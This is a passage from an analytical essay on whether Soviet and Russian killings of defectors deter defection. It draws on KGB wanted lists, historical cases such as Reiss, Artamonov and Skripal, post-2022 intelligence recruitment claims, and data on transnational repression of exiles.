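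Anyone allowed to read the wanted lists could have seen that this was a mistake. In the partial copy of the 1969 edition, 359 of the 475 people had also appeared in the previous edition, which probably dated from 1963. The cross-references showed that the KGB had been looking for them for years without success. The 1979 edition even listed 80 people who were still inside the Soviet Union, some of whom had avoided arrest for more than thirty years.

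Artush Hovanesyan, the KGB officer who brought the 1969 list to the West, walked across the Turkish border with his wife in 1972. The list contained hundreds of examples of what the KGB did to defectors and showed how seldom it caught them. Nobody knows whether Hovanesyan had studied the list, and one case proves little, but he was among the few people who could have compared the KGB's threats with its record of carrying them out.

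Other penalties were much more certain than assassination. A Soviet defector could expect to lose home, career and country, and the KGB watched relatives and read their letters. If an officer valued those losses at 30 and was sure to suffer them, assassination would add an expected loss of only 0.4 at the true rate of killing. The lists are therefore no evidence that killings kept officers loyal, because the fear of never seeing their parents again could explain that loyalty just as well.

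Vladislav Krasnov's figures show no surge in defections after the Soviet Union became less harsh, but his two counts aren't really comparable. Krasnov, a Soviet journalist who had defected in 1962, studied 470 entries in the KGB's 1969 list for people who defected after the war, or about 20 a year. From public sources, he counted 226 more defections between 1969 and 1984, or about 15 a year. The KGB recorded defections that never reached the newspapers, and Krasnov had only part of its list. Soviet border controls could also have kept the numbers down even without fear of assassination.

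### Did the later KGB kill defectors at all?

Two claims by the historian Adrian Hänni seem to conflict. In the essay on audiences discussed earlier, he writes that by the 1960s at the latest, the KGB was killing defectors as a warning to its own officers. But he and Miguel Grossmann have also written that the later Soviet Union did not kill defectors from its intelligence services.

The clearest case of the Soviet Union killing an intelligence defector is the murder of Ignace Reiss in 1937. Nikolai Khokhlov survived his poisoning, and Bogdan Stashinsky's two victims had never worked for the KGB. Yuri Andropov was willing to approve the executions of Yuri Nosenko and Oleg Lyalin, but both were still living in the West when the Soviet Union collapsed.

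Nikolai Artamonov is the closest to an exception. He was a naval officer who defected in 1959 and worked for American intelligence under the name Nicholas Shadrin. He died in December 1975 while the KGB was abducting him from Austria. Kalugin, who took part, called the death an accident. Artamonov had not been an intelligence officer when he defected, so his case doesn't contradict Hänni and Grossmann.

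The two claims fit together if Hänni's essay describes what the KGB wanted its officers to believe, and the work with Grossmann describes what the KGB managed to do. From the 1960s, officers could learn of death sentences in absentia, manhunts, older killings, and informants caught and shot at home, but they had no recent example of a KGB defector killed abroad by the agency. If the warning deterred officers in those decades, it did so mostly because of executions inside the Soviet Union and earlier killings.

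### After Salisbury and after 2022

The 2018 attack on Sergei Skripal gave Russian officers a recent example of retaliation, but it has not stopped defections altogether. Gleb Karakulov, a captain in the service that guards Vladimir Putin, fled with his family in October 2022, and the pilot Maxim Kuzminov flew to Ukraine in August 2023. Two cases can't show whether the number of defections has gone up or down.

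Western intelligence chiefs say the war in Ukraine has helped them recruit Russians. In July 2023 William Burns, then director of the CIA, called Russian disaffection "a once-in-a-generation opportunity" for his agency. That month Richard Moore, then head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, invited Russians to do as others had done over the previous 18 months and "join hands with us". Neither agency has published recruitment figures, and both had an interest in making these claims. A Russian who believes that others have gone over safely will be less afraid to follow, and the claims also encourage Moscow to suspect its own staff.

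Even if the claims are accurate, they don't show that killing fails to deter. The war gave many Russians new reasons to change sides, so more of them could have volunteered after 2022 than before, even if the attack on Skripal deterred others.

Moscow has also made it harder for people with secrets to leave. Besides the restrictions on current and former security employees, Riehle describes limits since the 2022 invasion on foreign travel by lawmakers, governors and senior managers of state companies. KCSI, a centre for intelligence research at King's College London, reports that at least nine FSB departments help to pursue or harass Russians abroad, and that one of them also looks for potential defectors inside Russia. These measures suggest that the government does not fully trust its reputation for killing traitors to prevent defections.

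Any fall in recruitment is hard to attribute to the killings, because surveillance and expulsions could also explain it. Cunliffe (2023), in *Cyber-enabled tradecraft and contemporary espionage*, argues that biometric checkpoints, smart cameras and growing numbers of watchers are again making it too dangerous for Western officers to meet sources in Moscow. During the Cold War, the CIA and MI6 successfully ran only a handful of agents inside the city, most of them volunteers. Oleg Gordievsky, one of MI6's best sources in the KGB, avoided operational contact when he was back there. If few Russians inform today, the reason may be that they expect the FSB to catch them at home or that no Western officer can reach them, neither of which has much to do with poisonings in England. The expulsion of hundreds of Russian intelligence officers from Europe has also left fewer of them in places where they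 could easily defect.

The killings may have had a clearer effect on how defectors live than on how many there are. After the Salisbury attack, British police contacted Russian exiles about their safety. The Skripals have stayed in hiding, and did not testify in person to Lord Hughes's inquiry because of the risk. But protection did not become strict everywhere. Oleg Smolenkov's family bought a house in the United States under their own name in June 2018, three months after Salisbury. They left it in 2019, when the Russian press revealed where they were.

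Russia also kept trying to kill defectors. Riehle cites a *New York Times* report that it planned to assassinate Aleksandr Poteyev in the United States in 2019, but the operation failed. Poteyev had worked for Russia's foreign intelligence service and betrayed its network of undercover agents in the United States.

Better protection lowers the danger to defectors but also makes defecting less attractive, because living under a false name, cut off from old friends, is worse than living freely. Suppose, for illustration, that an officer would gain 50 by defecting, would lose 100 if killed, and sees a 40 percent chance of being killed. Defecting is then worth 10 more than staying. Strict protection might cut the chance to 20 percent and the gain to 35. Defecting would then be worth 15 more than staying, so the adversary's response would have more than cancelled the threat. If hiding cut the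 gain to 15 instead, the officer would stay, and the killing would have deterred the defection by making life afterward less attractive.

### Exiles who fall silent

Researchers know much more about activists and journalists in exile than about intelligence officers. They call a government's attempts to silence or punish current and former citizens abroad *transnational repression*, which ranges from online threats to murder. Trenta and Avramov report that the political scientist Alexander Dukalskis found 83 attempted or completed assassinations in a database he compiled of more than 1,177 cases.

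That is about 7 percent of the acts he recorded, but an exile's chance of being attacked is far smaller, since most exiles never appear in the database. The 83 cases also include failed attempts and involve many governments, and most of the targets never held state secrets.

Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, keeps a separate count. *The Golden Age of Transnational Repression* (Schenkkan, 2025) reports its totals for 2014 to 2024: 48 governments committed 1,219 physical incidents in 103 countries, and China was responsible for 272 of them. In most physical cases, the host country helps by detaining people and sending them home, often through its immigration system. A defector whom the host's intelligence service is sheltering has much less to fear from such detention and return.

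*Distance is Not a Shield* (Klyszcz, 2025) attributes 86 of the incidents, about eight a year, to Russia, the fourth most active government in the data. It also cites an estimate that 10,000 to 15,000 Russian activists and their relatives were living abroad in late 2023. Even if every incident had involved one of them, fewer than one in a thousand would have been targeted in a given year. Press reports miss some incidents, but the true risk would have to be many times higher to reach the levels that deter people in the examples above.

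Russia seems to attack former intelligence officers less often than Chechen exiles. Riehle counts at least twenty Chechen leaders and supporters targeted in assassination operations outside Russia between 2004 and 2019, twelve of them in Turkey. Only a few attacks and plots against former Russian intelligence officers are known from those years.

Repression seems to make some exiles quieter. Schenkkan describes how it affects what people abroad will write and whom they meet, and how digital surveillance makes sources afraid to talk to exiled journalists. Some of the best evidence comes from the sociologist Dana Moss, who interviewed Libyan and Syrian activists in the United States and Britain. Before the 2011 uprisings, many had avoided criticising their governments in public because they feared informers in their own communities and reprisals against relatives at home. Many spoke openly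 once the revolts began. Since they already held these opinions, fear is a convincing explanation for their earlier silence.

The Russian evidence is less clear. Klyszcz reports that Russian activists tend to do less after they leave the country, but the study he cites attributes this to disillusionment with opposition politics and the practical difficulties of moving. Exiled Russian news outlets had lost about half of their website traffic by September 2024, though blocked websites and lost audiences may explain much of that. Many exiles remain active. In 2022 the Free Buryatia Foundation, an exile group, gave legal advice to 350 Russians who wanted to avoid fighting in Ukraine.

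Exiled activists face a different choice from intelligence officers. An activist can write less one month and more the next, or criticise a minister but not the president, so even a mild threat can produce some silence. An officer either defects or doesn't, usually only once, and may already have decided that staying is worse. A defector also can't take back secrets already handed over, whereas an exile who stops publishing can hope that the state will lose interest. Moss's interviews show that threats can keep people quiet for years, but many of those people had relatives within the government's reach and often worried more about their relatives' safety than their own.
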